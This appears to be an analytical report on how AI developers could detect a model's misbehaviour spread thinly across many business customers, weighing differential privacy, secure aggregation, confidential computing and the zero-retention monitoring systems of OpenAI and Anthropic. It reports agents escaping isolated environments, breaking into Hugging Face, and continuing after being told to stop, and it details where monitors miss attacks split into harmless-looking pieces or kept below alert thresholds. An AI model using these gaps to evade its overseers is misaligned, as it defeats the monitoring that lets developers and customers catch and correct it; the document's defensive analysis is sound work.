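The privacy parameter ε limits how much one contributor can change the probability of any result, to a factor of at most e^ε. This factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10, which is a very weak guarantee. The other parameter, δ, is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit, such as one in a million, and can be zero.

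The formula does not specify whether a contributor is a message, a conversation, a person or a whole customer. *Urania*, Google's differentially private counterpart to Clio, protects single conversations, which is not enough for a company that has many. If a company has ten conversations, each with an ε of 1, the guarantee for the company as a whole has an ε of 10. Anthropic's privacy standard for published clusters treats exposing a recognisable company's unannounced product plans as a harm, and such plans could appear in all ten conversations. To protect business customers, the formula should therefore count each customer as one contributor.

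### Forty customers out of 10,000

Suppose that 40 of 10,000 customers show a pattern, such as using a package that none of them had used before. Each customer counts once, however often it uses the package, and ε is 1.

If the developer holds the records, it can count the 40 customers and add noise once, to the total. The usual choice is Laplace noise, whose probability density at x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 1.4 customers when ε = 1. The published total would usually be between 38 and 42, so the pattern would still be visible.

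If the customers do not trust anyone with their true answers, each can add noise before reporting. In the simplest method, called randomised response, a customer tells the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73%, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. Even without the pattern, about 2,690 customers would answer yes, give or take 44. The 40 affected customers would add only about 18 to that. Once the developer corrects for the false answers, its estimate of the number of affected customers has a standard deviation of

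√N × e^(ε/2) / (e^ε − 1)

With 10,000 customers, the noise has a standard deviation of about 96 customers, so a pattern present in 0.4% of them, or 40 customers, can't be reliably detected. The developer would need about 1.4 million customers for a pattern at that rate to stand out by five standard deviations.

A widespread bias is much easier to find. In the package example, about 1,820 of the 10,000 companies would use the package in a given month, compared with about 200 without the bias. That excess would be obvious even with noise of 96. If the bias applied to only 1 in 50 of the relevant tasks, the month's score would be about 2.5 even without noise. Noise added to the total would hardly change this score, but noise added by each customer would reduce it to about 0.4.

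Google had a similar experience finding new words that people type on its phone keyboard, Gboard. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* reports that an earlier method, which added noise on each phone, took weeks and often failed in languages with few users. It also gave each phone only a weak privacy guarantee against the server, with an ε of 10 per day. A newer method, which adds the noise centrally inside protected hardware, found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

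### The cost of asking again

Each further answer weakens the guarantee. If the developer asks one question with an ε of 1 and another with an ε of 2, the combined ε is 3. To keep the total ε at 1 over 12 monthly counts, the developer must give each count an ε of 1/12, which raises the noise on each count from 1.4 customers to 17. With 100 questions and the same total ε, the noise would be 141 customers. Gaussian noise grows more slowly, with the square root of the number of questions, but it requires a δ above zero. If δ is one in a million, 100 questions would still add noise of roughly 50 customers to each answer, enough to hide the 40 affected customers.

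Questions about separate groups of customers are an exception. If the developer counts banks, hospitals and shops separately, and each customer belongs to only one group, all the counts together cause no more privacy loss than a single count.

The privacy guarantee also makes it harder to find a package that nobody suspects. If each company may report up to 20 package names a month, it can affect 20 counts, so each count needs 20 times as much noise, or about 28 customers. The system must also withhold rare names, because a name might reveal a company's private project. Under the rule that *Urania* uses to select keywords, with an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, a name would appear only if its noisy count exceeded 263. A package at 40 companies would almost never appear, but the biased package at 1,820 companies always would.

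If the developer started from a public list of package names, it would not need to hide the names. But on a list of 500,000 names, noise alone would raise the largest count to about 250. The developer could therefore easily find 40 affected companies if it already suspected the package, but would have little chance of finding them by searching the whole list.

### Private summaries in practice

*Urania* begins like Clio, by turning conversations into vectors and clustering them. It adds noise when it calculates the cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster, and it drops clusters whose noisy count is too low. It then samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model assigns each one up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that describes the cluster is given only the most common keywords,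 so it has no private text to repeat.

Google's researchers compared *Urania* with a simplified version of Clio on public chats. A model acting as judge preferred *Urania*'s summaries 62% to 70% of the time, perhaps because they were broader. But when a model scored the two kinds of summary separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5. At the weakest privacy setting (total ε of about 17), *Urania* covered 72% of the topics that the Clio-like system found. At the strongest (total ε of about 5), it covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300.

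The fixed keyword list causes further losses. When someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, *Urania* filed the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". The name of an obscure package would be unlikely to appear on the list.

*Urania* improved privacy only slightly in a simple test, in which researchers tried to tell from the summaries whether one sensitive medical conversation was among 100. They scored 0.58 against the Clio-like system and 0.53 against *Urania*, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. The improvement was larger against the harder attack in *CLIOPATRA*. When *Urania* used an ε of 25, only 15% to 51% of the diseases the attack named were correct, compared with all of them against Clio. With an ε of 50, 58% to 100% were correct. The noise can therefore help in practice even at an ε of 25, which formally guarantees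 almost nothing.

Differential privacy works well for describing common uses. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied *Urania* to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. It described about 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04, taking one conversation as the unit of privacy. It also counted how often users named each of 200 artists, much as a developer might count packages from a list. However, it used a random sample and dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, so a pattern in 40 conversations would not have appeared as a cluster.

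A system can preserve more detail if analysts know their questions in advance. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) sorted records into increasingly specific categories and released an artificial table with similar statistics. With an ε of 1, a model using this table correctly answered 63% of factual questions about a set of real chats, compared with 6% using *Urania*'s summaries. The difference is partly because the test matches what SHIP was built for. Rare categories still fall below the noise threshold, so SHIP has a model guess which ones are missing. A model might guess "configuration tools", but it is unlikely to guess the name of one obscure package.

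SHIP also handled sequences poorly. When artificial conversations moved through several topics, it recovered too many short paths and lost the long ones. Each complete path was rare, even if its topics were common. A divided plan may be hard to find for the same reason, since it consists of ordinary steps in a rare combination.

### Adding up answers that nobody can read

The example with noise of 1.4 assumes that somebody holds the true answers. With secure aggregation, nobody has to, because participants hide their numbers with random values that cancel out in the total. Suppose companies A, B and C have the answers 1, 0 and 1. A and B agree on the number 57, which A adds to its answer and B subtracts. In the same way, B adds 31 and C subtracts it, and A adds 12 and C subtracts it. A then reports 70, B reports −26 and C reports −42. No single report reveals a company's answer, but the three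 add up to the true total of 2.

The total can still reveal a company's answer. If the developer secretly controlled A and B, it could subtract their answers from the total and learn C's. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains that some systems therefore combine secure aggregation with differential privacy. Each of the 10,000 customers adds about a hundredth of the required noise, and the total has noise of 1.4, the same as if a trusted party had added it and far less than 96. But the customers have to coordinate, and they can only add up numbers they have agreed on. Someone still has to turn each company's sessions into numbers, which is difficult if nobody knows what to look for.

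Confidential computing can handle the text itself. It uses processors that encrypt a program's memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it, and that prove to outsiders which program is running. This proof is called remote attestation. Cheu and colleagues describe a system that Google uses to study AI features on phones:

1. The phone checks a public log of approved programs, encrypts its data and attaches a policy listing the programs that may process them.
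2. A key service, itself running in protected hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs.
3. A small language model reads one upload at a time and assigns it to a category. The system then resets the model, so nothing carries over to the next upload.
4. Another program counts the categories and adds noise. Google's analysts see only the noisy counts.

Google has used this system to learn which topics people record with its Recorder app. The programs are open source, so outsiders can check what they do. The policy also limits how many times the system may use an upload, which stops analysts from weakening the guarantee with repeated queries.

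The privacy guarantee applies to each upload separately, so someone who uploads every day gets a weaker guarantee than the stated ε. Users must also trust that the processor's maker does not collude with Google. The length of encrypted data, a program's running time and its memory use can also reveal information, which the system does not yet prevent.

Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* lists model drift and hidden biases as problems that private analytics could reveal. Both resemble a repeated bias, although Google's examples are accidental faults, such as a translation model that struggles with new slang.

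OpenAI is also interested in using confidential computing for safety checks. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX, Tetali argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access to customers' data. The abstract gives no results and calls this an open area of exploration. It lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges. Appeals and incidents are hard because both may require someone to look at what happened in one customer's account.

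### Detecting without tracing

Differential privacy, by design, prevents a developer from identifying the customers involved in a spread attack. The developer can learn that about 40 customers show a pattern, because adding or removing any one customer barely changes that total. A list of the 40 would depend entirely on individual customers' records, so the guarantee rules it out.

Suppose the developer nevertheless asked about each of the 10,000 customers separately, with an ε of 1. Each answer would be correct about 73% of the time. The developer would flag about 29 of the 40 affected customers, but also about 2,680 unaffected ones, so only about 1 in 90 flagged customers would be affected. For half of the flagged customers to be affected, ε would have to be about 5.5, which would let one customer's records change the probability of a result by a factor of about 250.

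These systems are designed around this limit. To evaluate *Urania*, its developers needed to know which conversation belonged to which summary, but they note that this mapping "violates DP and is never returned". Chen and colleagues exclude questions about individual records, which they call "inherently less compatible with privacy". Anthropic can trace results through the safety version of Clio, which has no mathematical privacy guarantee.

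The developer could still narrow the search by dividing the 10,000 customers into 20 groups, by industry or programming language, and counting the affected customers in each. The noise would be only 1.4 per group, because counts of separate groups use no more of the privacy budget than one count. If nearly all 40 affected customers were in one group, that would be a good clue to the cause. The developer could also publish the package's name and let every company search its own code.

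A divided plan is much harder to detect under differential privacy because it involves few customers. Suppose a plan involves three customers, and an alarm would go off by chance in 1 of 10,000 checks if their records were left out. With an ε of 1 per customer and a δ of zero, including their records can multiply that chance by at most e³, or about 20, so the alarm would catch the plan at most 0.2% of the time. Cleverer analysis, a better model or more computing power would not change this limit.

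Confidential computing does not have this limit unless the developer combines it with differential privacy. The hardware enforces whatever rule its programs contain. A rule could, for example, release the names of affected companies once 30 of them had the same package that no user had requested. In a system like Google's, companies would have to accept the rule before sending any data, because the key service gives keys only to programs listed in the policy at the time of upload.

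## Monitoring when the records stay with the customer

Many business customers will not let a developer keep their text. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced customer-held monitoring, in which software scans records that the customer stores and sends the developer only limited signals. This could catch a hacker who spreads an operation over many of one company's sessions. It would probably miss an attack spread across many companies, because actions that look harmless at each company would raise no alerts for the developer to combine. The software could also send counts of the model's choices. These counts would expose the package bias, but the developer might need customers' permission to combine them.

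### Why firms want zero data retention

By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and it promises zero data retention only to customers it has approved. Safety software still checks each request, but the older systems assess each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The one exception to zero retention is an image that software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for staff to review because the law requires the company to report such material.

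OpenAI also collects account details, billing information and usage statistics. In the package example, these would show how much each of the 10,000 companies used the model, but not which packages the model chose.

Regulated firms have practical reasons to keep the records themselves. Companies told Anthropic that whenever another vendor stores their data, they have to notify their own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Many also have to follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. The companies accepted that a person should sometimes review a suspicious session, but wanted their own staff, who already have the training and clearance, to do it.

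Stored text can also end up in court. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in a copyright suit brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data.

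### The dispute over 30 days

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days' retention even for customers whose contracts promised none. Anthropic wanted to detect attacks that span many requests, which requires stored records. For example, requests made with stolen credentials may look ordinary one at a time and stand out only when compared with the customer's usual traffic. This is a strong argument for keeping records, but not for any particular retention period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic did not claim that detection needs exactly 30 days.

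Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under this rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret questions, also declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, because doing so would have exposed the questions. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it, but still called the rule essential.

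OpenAI, by contrast, said on August 19 that it would keep offering zero data retention for its strongest models, and it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. It still agreed with Anthropic about the underlying problem. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

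Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1 and opened a public beta on November 23. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, so for up to 12 weeks some customers used these models without the records that Anthropic had called essential. Anthropic probably still believed its argument, but a developer can't easily insist on full records when its main rival doesn't.

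### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI began rolling out its system to API customers on September 22. The consultancy Convective describes the process from OpenAI's implementation guide in Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*:

1. A safety classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
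3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy. If the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record.
4. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

OpenAI can use the alert to decide whether to act against the account, though its staff cannot read the flagged text. A customer that wants to appeal can investigate using its own records and choose what to share.

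The first step matters most for a spread attack. Nothing about the obscure package would trigger a classifier, so only sampled cases would be kept. If OpenAI sampled 1% of interactions, about 20 of the month's 2,000 choices of the package would be kept, in roughly 20 companies' storage. Without the bias, about two would be kept. Anyone who could see all 20 together would be suspicious, but each company would have only one record of an ordinary-looking choice.

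OpenAI can also impose other arrangements on particular customers by written notice. Under one, called Private Retention, it stores encrypted records on its own infrastructure and keeps staff from reading them unless the law requires it. Under another, Safety Retention, it may keep interactions that its classifiers flag and let staff read them, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. These powers are useful once somebody suspects a customer's account, but Safety Retention would not reveal the biased package because it covers only what the classifiers flag.

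*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that a promise about employees doesn't cover systems, since the scanning software has to decrypt the text to read it. OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ*, which concerns customer-managed keys in general, supports this point: OpenAI's systems use the customer's key service to encrypt and decrypt data, and can do so only with the customer's permission. This access is a privacy weakness, but it also means that software already able to read a session for signs of a cyberattack could count the packages in it, if its designers and the customer allowed it to report the result.

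OpenAI is also testing Private Inference with a small group of companies. The system uses confidential computing to hide prompts and responses from OpenAI, even while the model is processing them. Any counting would then have to happen inside the protected hardware or on the customer's side.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system keeps more records. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, customers using its Mythos and Fable models must still retain their prompts and responses for 30 days, but they can use their own cloud storage and hold the encryption keys. An investigator who learned about the package could therefore ask a company to search a month of its sessions, not just a sample. The customer should keep these records where its own AI agents cannot change them, because the records are also evidence of what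 the agents did.

It is unclear how often the software scans the records. Metz, reporting for Bloomberg, describes "occasional 15-minute scans", which Anews' *Anthropic rolls out zero-data-retention option for advanced AI models* (2026) retells as scans every 15 minutes. Anthropic has said that the software analyses a rolling window of traffic, without giving its length. The software can connect two events only if both are in the window, so the window's length limits what it can find.

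When the software finds a possible threat, it creates a report called a Safety Case. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi lists its contents as a harm category, the case's status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The report contains no prompts or responses, so the customer's security team has to look up the transcripts in its own storage. The team then reports back to Anthropic, which receives monitoring metadata but cannot open the transcripts.

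Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* reports that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and all data stays within its environment. Metz, who does not distinguish between platforms, reports that Anthropic receives an alert whenever the customer does. If nothing leaves Bedrock, AWS would see alerts there that Anthropic would not.

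Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems have become quite similar. In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. Gogia thought the approach was technically feasible but hard to verify, and noted that someone still has to investigate. With both systems, much of that work now falls to the customer, and a large bank can staff it more easily than a small software firm can.

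Both systems mainly monitor for misuse by people, but they also cover some misbehaviour by models. Anthropic's can flag an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database when its user did not intend this. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues after someone tells it to stop. Both actions look wrong to the company where they happen, unlike adding a working package to a project.

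### Whether the software compares customers

The companies' announcements don't make clear whether the software compares records from different customers or only sessions from the same customer. Anthropic wants to correlate data "across time and accounts", and OpenAI mentions bad actors who coordinate across accounts. But a large customer may have many accounts, so both descriptions also fit software that analyzes each customer's records separately.

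Several features make this narrower reading more likely. Each customer's records are stored separately, under separate keys, and each alert goes to the customer whose records caused it. If a Safety Case drew on two companies' transcripts, neither company could see the whole case without seeing the other's records. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, Anthropic also has no single place to compare all of its model's customers.

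If the narrower reading is right, these systems could also miss some of the human misuse that motivated them. Suppose a hacker steals API keys from three companies and uses each for a third of an operation. Software that scans each company separately could flag unusual traffic at all three, and the developer might notice that the alerts are similar. But the developer could not read the sessions to confirm that one person was behind them.

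### What alerts leave out

In the package example, about 82% of the companies would have no mention of the obscure package in their records for any given month, and most of the rest would have only one. No sensible rule would raise an alert over one use of a working package.

The developer would also miss small increases in more common actions. In the earlier example of an attack that raises each customer's average from 10 events a month to 11, the pooled counts from 10,000 customers gave a score of 32. If the developer instead received an alert only when a customer's own count was five standard deviations above normal, all the customers together would send about two alerts a year without the attack and nine with it. The developer could easily wait months before noticing anything.

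A lower threshold would recover much of the lost information. If the software sent a signal whenever a customer's score passed 2, the developer would receive about 230 signals a month without the attack and 460 with it. The monthly total without an attack normally varies by only about 15, so the attack would give a pooled score of about 15. But software watching 10,000 patterns at this threshold would produce about 230 false signals a month at each customer, far too many for its security team to investigate. The software would have to send them to the developer just to be counted, and sending the counts themselves would be simpler and more informative.

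Alerts could still expose a clumsier attack. Suppose the model takes 2,000 harmful actions in a month, and 1% look bad enough to raise an alert. Nobody would notice those 20 alerts in a broad category such as "cyber misuse" if it normally had 1,000 a month, give or take about 32. But they would be obvious in a narrow category that normally had five, such as "installed software without being asked". The developer can therefore improve detection by using more specific labels, without seeing any more text. The developer would also have good reason to suspect the model if 20 customers' security teams independently reported that no employee had requested the installation.

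This would not help with the divided plan, because probably none of its three pieces would trigger an alert. Even if one did, the record of an earlier piece might have expired after 30 days.

### What the software could send instead

The developer needs little information from customers to detect a repeated bias. Once a month, the software could count how often the model added each package on a public list when the user had not asked for it. Even a yes or no from each company would be enough, since about 1,820 companies would answer yes if the bias were present, compared with 200 if it were not.

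Replacing package names with coded versions would not protect customers much, because anyone could encode every name on the public list and match the results. Secure aggregation, which reveals only the totals, would protect them better.

The software would have to produce these counts routinely, because by the time someone suspects a new model, the text that shows how often the old one chose the package may have expired.

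The developer could also send the software new queries after learning of a threat, much as the US Food and Drug Administration queries medical records that stay with the organisations that hold them. If a security researcher reported the package, the developer could ask how many projects had acquired it in the past 30 days. This works for a bias that is still active, but it cannot find a package nobody has thought to ask about.

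Different forms of spread attack require different counts. To detect the campaign of messages to the volunteer, the software would have to report the outside addresses that the model wrote to. That could reveal a law firm's clients or a company's merger talks. A rule could allow an address to be released only if copies at 100 or more companies had written to it that month. This would protect most private contacts and still reveal the address of the volunteer, who received messages from about 1,000 companies. It would also reveal popular support addresses, which the developer could recognise and ignore.

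A similar minimum would make it impossible to find the divided plan, because the plan involves only three companies. To find it, the software would have to report rare names from every session, and the developer would face the same 500,000 groups of matching names as before, but without the text needed to judge them.

| What the developer receives | Repeated bias | Common target | Divided plan | What it could reveal about a customer |
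|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts about suspected harm | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | The kinds of problem it has had |
| Counts of packages on a public list | Yes | No | No | The software it uses, unless the system hides each company's counts |
| Addresses contacted by at least 100 customers | No | Yes | No | Little about any single company |
| Rare names from every session | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, with access to text | Its projects, suppliers and contacts |
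| Full text | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Almost everything it does with the model |

The package counts are probably the best place to start, because they reveal little about each customer and could help find an attack that reaches thousands of companies. But the developer would also need counts of other choices, such as cloud services and security settings.

Customers would reasonably want proof that the software sends only what they have agreed to. As of August, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. The companies could help by publishing the code that prepares the counts and by letting each customer inspect its own report before the software sends it.

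### Permission to combine records

A developer may be legally allowed to scan a customer's records but not to combine them with anyone else's. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A business customer is usually the controller, and the developer is its processor. Article 28 lets a processor use the data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise.

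Scanning a bank's sessions to protect the bank can fit within those instructions. But combining the bank's sessions with those of 9,999 other companies to check whether the model is misbehaving looks more like the developer's own purpose. If so, the developer becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. It could rely on "legitimate interests", but it would have to show that the use is necessary and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. The regulation's preamble names network and information security as a possible legitimate interest, so the developer would have a serious argument, though it might not succeed.

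The GDPR covers only personal data, such as the volunteer's email address. A package's name is not normally personal data. Properly anonymous totals are also outside the regulation, but the software may have to read personal data to produce them, and that reading needs a legal basis. Counting package names from structured requests therefore raises fewer difficulties than having a model read whole conversations.

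HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, addresses combining data more directly. A contract may allow a hospital's contractor to combine the hospital's patient data with other hospitals' data for analyses that relate to those hospitals' health care operations. Whether a search for a misbehaving AI model qualifies is debatable. OpenAI signs contracts of this type with health organisations and allows some of their patient data under Private Retention. Apeksha Kaushik of the research firm Gartner says in CBINEWS's report that monitoring designed around zero data retention may fit the GDPR and HIPAA, depending on the details and on regulators' guidance.

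For source code and business plans, the contract usually matters more than data-protection law. OpenAI's documentation distinguishes customers' content from metadata derived from it, such as a classifier's output, and zero data retention keeps the content out of the abuse logs. A risk score is clearly metadata, but a package name copied from the model's reply is harder to classify because it was part of the content. A developer that wants to collect counts of such names should specify this in the contract rather than rely on a broad reading of "metadata".

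It could make the counts a condition of using its strongest models, as Anthropic did with 30-day retention. Customers would probably object less to this than to retention, since a monthly tally of public package names reveals far less than a month of text. But the customer's agreement may not be enough. AWS runs the scans on Bedrock, so it would also have to agree to send the counts, and a law firm might first have to ask its clients.

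## What developers have noticed about their own models' behaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic both run software that looks for misbehaviour by the model rather than by the user. Most of this software covers work inside the two companies. OpenAI's version for customers examines one conversation at a time and would probably not detect the biased package. Accidental faults offer a rough test of how quickly a developer notices that its model has changed for many customers. In the two best-known cases, the developer's own tests missed the fault and users' complaints later exposed it.

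### What OpenAI checks in customers' agents

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build agents, describes a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions to check whether it is interpreting its instructions properly. The monitor concentrates on consequential steps, such as destructive changes and transfers of sensitive data. Because it works after the event, it can stop a conversation but cannot undo what the agent may already have done, such as deleting files.

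The monitor covers the newer of OpenAI's two main interfaces, the Responses API, but not the older one, Chat Completions, where other safety checks still apply. On the Responses API, it can stop a conversation only if the customer uses a feature that lets OpenAI recognise later requests as part of the same conversation. According to the technology news site Diario TI (2026), OpenAI monitors outside use this way only for models above the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework, and only when those models use tools.

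When the monitor raises an alert, the customer receives an identification number and uses it to look up the details. These identify the affected request and response, show whether OpenAI registered a block, and sometimes briefly describe the type of concern. They don't include a transcript, so the customer has to find the exchange in its own records. Under zero data retention, the description may be blank, in which case the customer would know which response to examine but not what might be wrong with it.

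Each alert concerns one conversation and goes to one project within a customer's account. If agents at 50 companies did the same odd thing, each company would get its own alert, and the guide describes no way to combine them. OpenAI could count the alerts, since it issues them all. But NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's staff do not routinely review cases from customers, so nobody there would normally read the sessions that triggered the alerts. The package example would probably produce no alerts, because adding a working package is unlike any of the consequential steps in the guide.

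OpenAI has also tried a method that doesn't need a list of bad behaviours. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find failures from users' responses. This is a sensible way to find problems that nobody anticipated, but it relies on the user noticing something wrong. An engineer who receives working code has nothing to object to, and the volunteer who receives thousands of messages would object, but not in a conversation with the model.

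### What OpenAI checks inside the company

OpenAI monitors its own agents much more thoroughly. After a model trained for long tasks misbehaved in ways that pre-release tests had not caught, the company paused internal access to it, then added monitoring of an agent's whole course of action before restoring limited access (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

On October 29, OpenAI described a wider system with four layers, which spends little computing power on most traffic and more on suspicious cases:

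1. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity and flag anything that might be concerning. The system also passes on a random 5% of the traffic they do not flag.
2. A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case and can read the agent's full history.
4. For sensitive work, such as training and evaluations, a further investigation compares the transcript with network logs and past incidents before deciding whether to alert a person.

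According to NDTV Profit, reviewers in the last layer also compare reports from different cases to find recurring patterns. Of the monitoring that either developer has published, this comes closest to a search for small actions that matter only in total. Some investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger, so a strange preference for one package could in principle appear in a report.

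Whether enough reports would mention the obscure package depends on the earlier layers. Suppose OpenAI applied the system to the 10,000 companies, and the reviewing model remarked on the package in 1 of every 100 cases it read. If it read all 2,000 of the month's cases, 20 reports would name the package, and someone comparing them could well notice. If the first layer flagged none of the cases, the reviewing model would read only the random 5%, or 100 cases, and produce about one such report. For internal use of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI skips the first layer, so the system is more likely to find a repeated bias in Codex's work for OpenAI's own programmers than it would be in work for customers.

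OpenAI has tested the strengthened system by replaying the recorded behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the point where the agents first escaped their isolated environment. The agents didn't break into Hugging Face until more than 30 hours after that point, so the alert would have left plenty of time to stop them. However, OpenAI strengthened the system after studying this incident, so the replay is better evidence that it would catch a repeat than that it would catch something new.

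A live case in September is more persuasive. During training, a model used the internet's address-lookup system to reach outside an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for its most advanced models while it improved their containment. However, both cases involved an escape, which looks wrong in a single agent's transcript, so neither shows whether OpenAI would notice an attack made up of many actions that each look fine.

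False alarms limit what OpenAI can do with its alerts. Diario TI reports that only alerts from the training of OpenAI's most advanced models can wake someone at night. Alerts about other traffic reach people during working hours, and OpenAI has switched them off for internal Codex use. Waiting until working hours matters a great deal when an agent is breaking into another company, but hardly at all for a spread attack that builds up over months.

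METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system, in use until July 21. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. A gap of that size would barely affect the count of a repeated bias. But if a plan were divided into three pieces spread at random through the traffic, there would be a 27% chance that at least one piece went unreviewed. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they found.

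### What Anthropic watches outside the company

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 states that in February 2026 Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage by its models in outside users' deployments. The company relied on what users and outside researchers chose to report, for example through the thumbs-down button, emails or social media posts.

Anthropic's internal monitoring was fairly extensive by comparison. For more than 90% of employees, a Claude model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced. This raised about 10,000 flags a week. Another model removed common false alarms, software summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The first model caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks designed to be subtle, but Anthropic had not tested the whole process. The process would also be hard to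 extend to customers, because if their agents produced a hundred times as much work, it would raise about a million flags a week.

Anthropic expected to hear from affected users about a significant share of any highly consequential incidents, even where it was not monitoring. That is reasonable for incidents that users can recognise. But Anthropic admitted that it had put only modest effort into checking how reliably people report bad behaviour, and it was not confident that its own employees, who know more about the model than customers do, would report every important type of problem.

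METR, the outside evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It too relied partly on the lack of major incidents, saying it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without one. That record is fair evidence that the model does not cause obvious trouble, but it is almost no evidence against the package bias, which would have produced no incidents in those weeks, however many companies had installed the package.

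METR also wanted Anthropic to state that its low estimate assumed no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. Such a company might have weaker safeguards than Anthropic and so give the model more opportunities for sabotage. The same concern applies to ordinary businesses, since few are likely to have a team that reads agents' transcripts every week.

By August, Anthropic had widened its monitoring, but the changes it described were internal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that after-the-fact monitoring had been extended to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. According to a security blog's reading of the company's August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one monitor covered all the output from common agent tools that included extended reasoning, while another sampled 0.2% or 0.02% of some other traffic.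 Researchers now read about 50 agents' records a week. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

Even a sample of 0.2% could reveal a repeated bias if somebody counted the right thing. Over three months, it would include about 12 choices of the obscure package across the 10,000 companies, compared with about one without the bias. But the chance that it would include all three pieces of a divided plan is 1 in 125 million.

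Outside the company, the main change was the 30-day retention rule, which Anthropic had introduced to detect misuse. Anthropic argued in its August report that outside use poses less risk because it is probably lower in volume and more conservative. That may well be right for the catastrophes the report considers, but it offers little reassurance about an attack spread across many customers' deployments, which would consist of work that looks conservative.

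### When a model changed for many customers by accident

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults in Anthropic's systems that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first fault began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic released a fix on September 4.

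The other two faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Although this was obviously wrong, Anthropic took about eight days to identify the problem and undo the change that caused it. The other fault sometimes made the model skip the most likely next word. It was especially hard to reproduce because it depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had debugging tools on.

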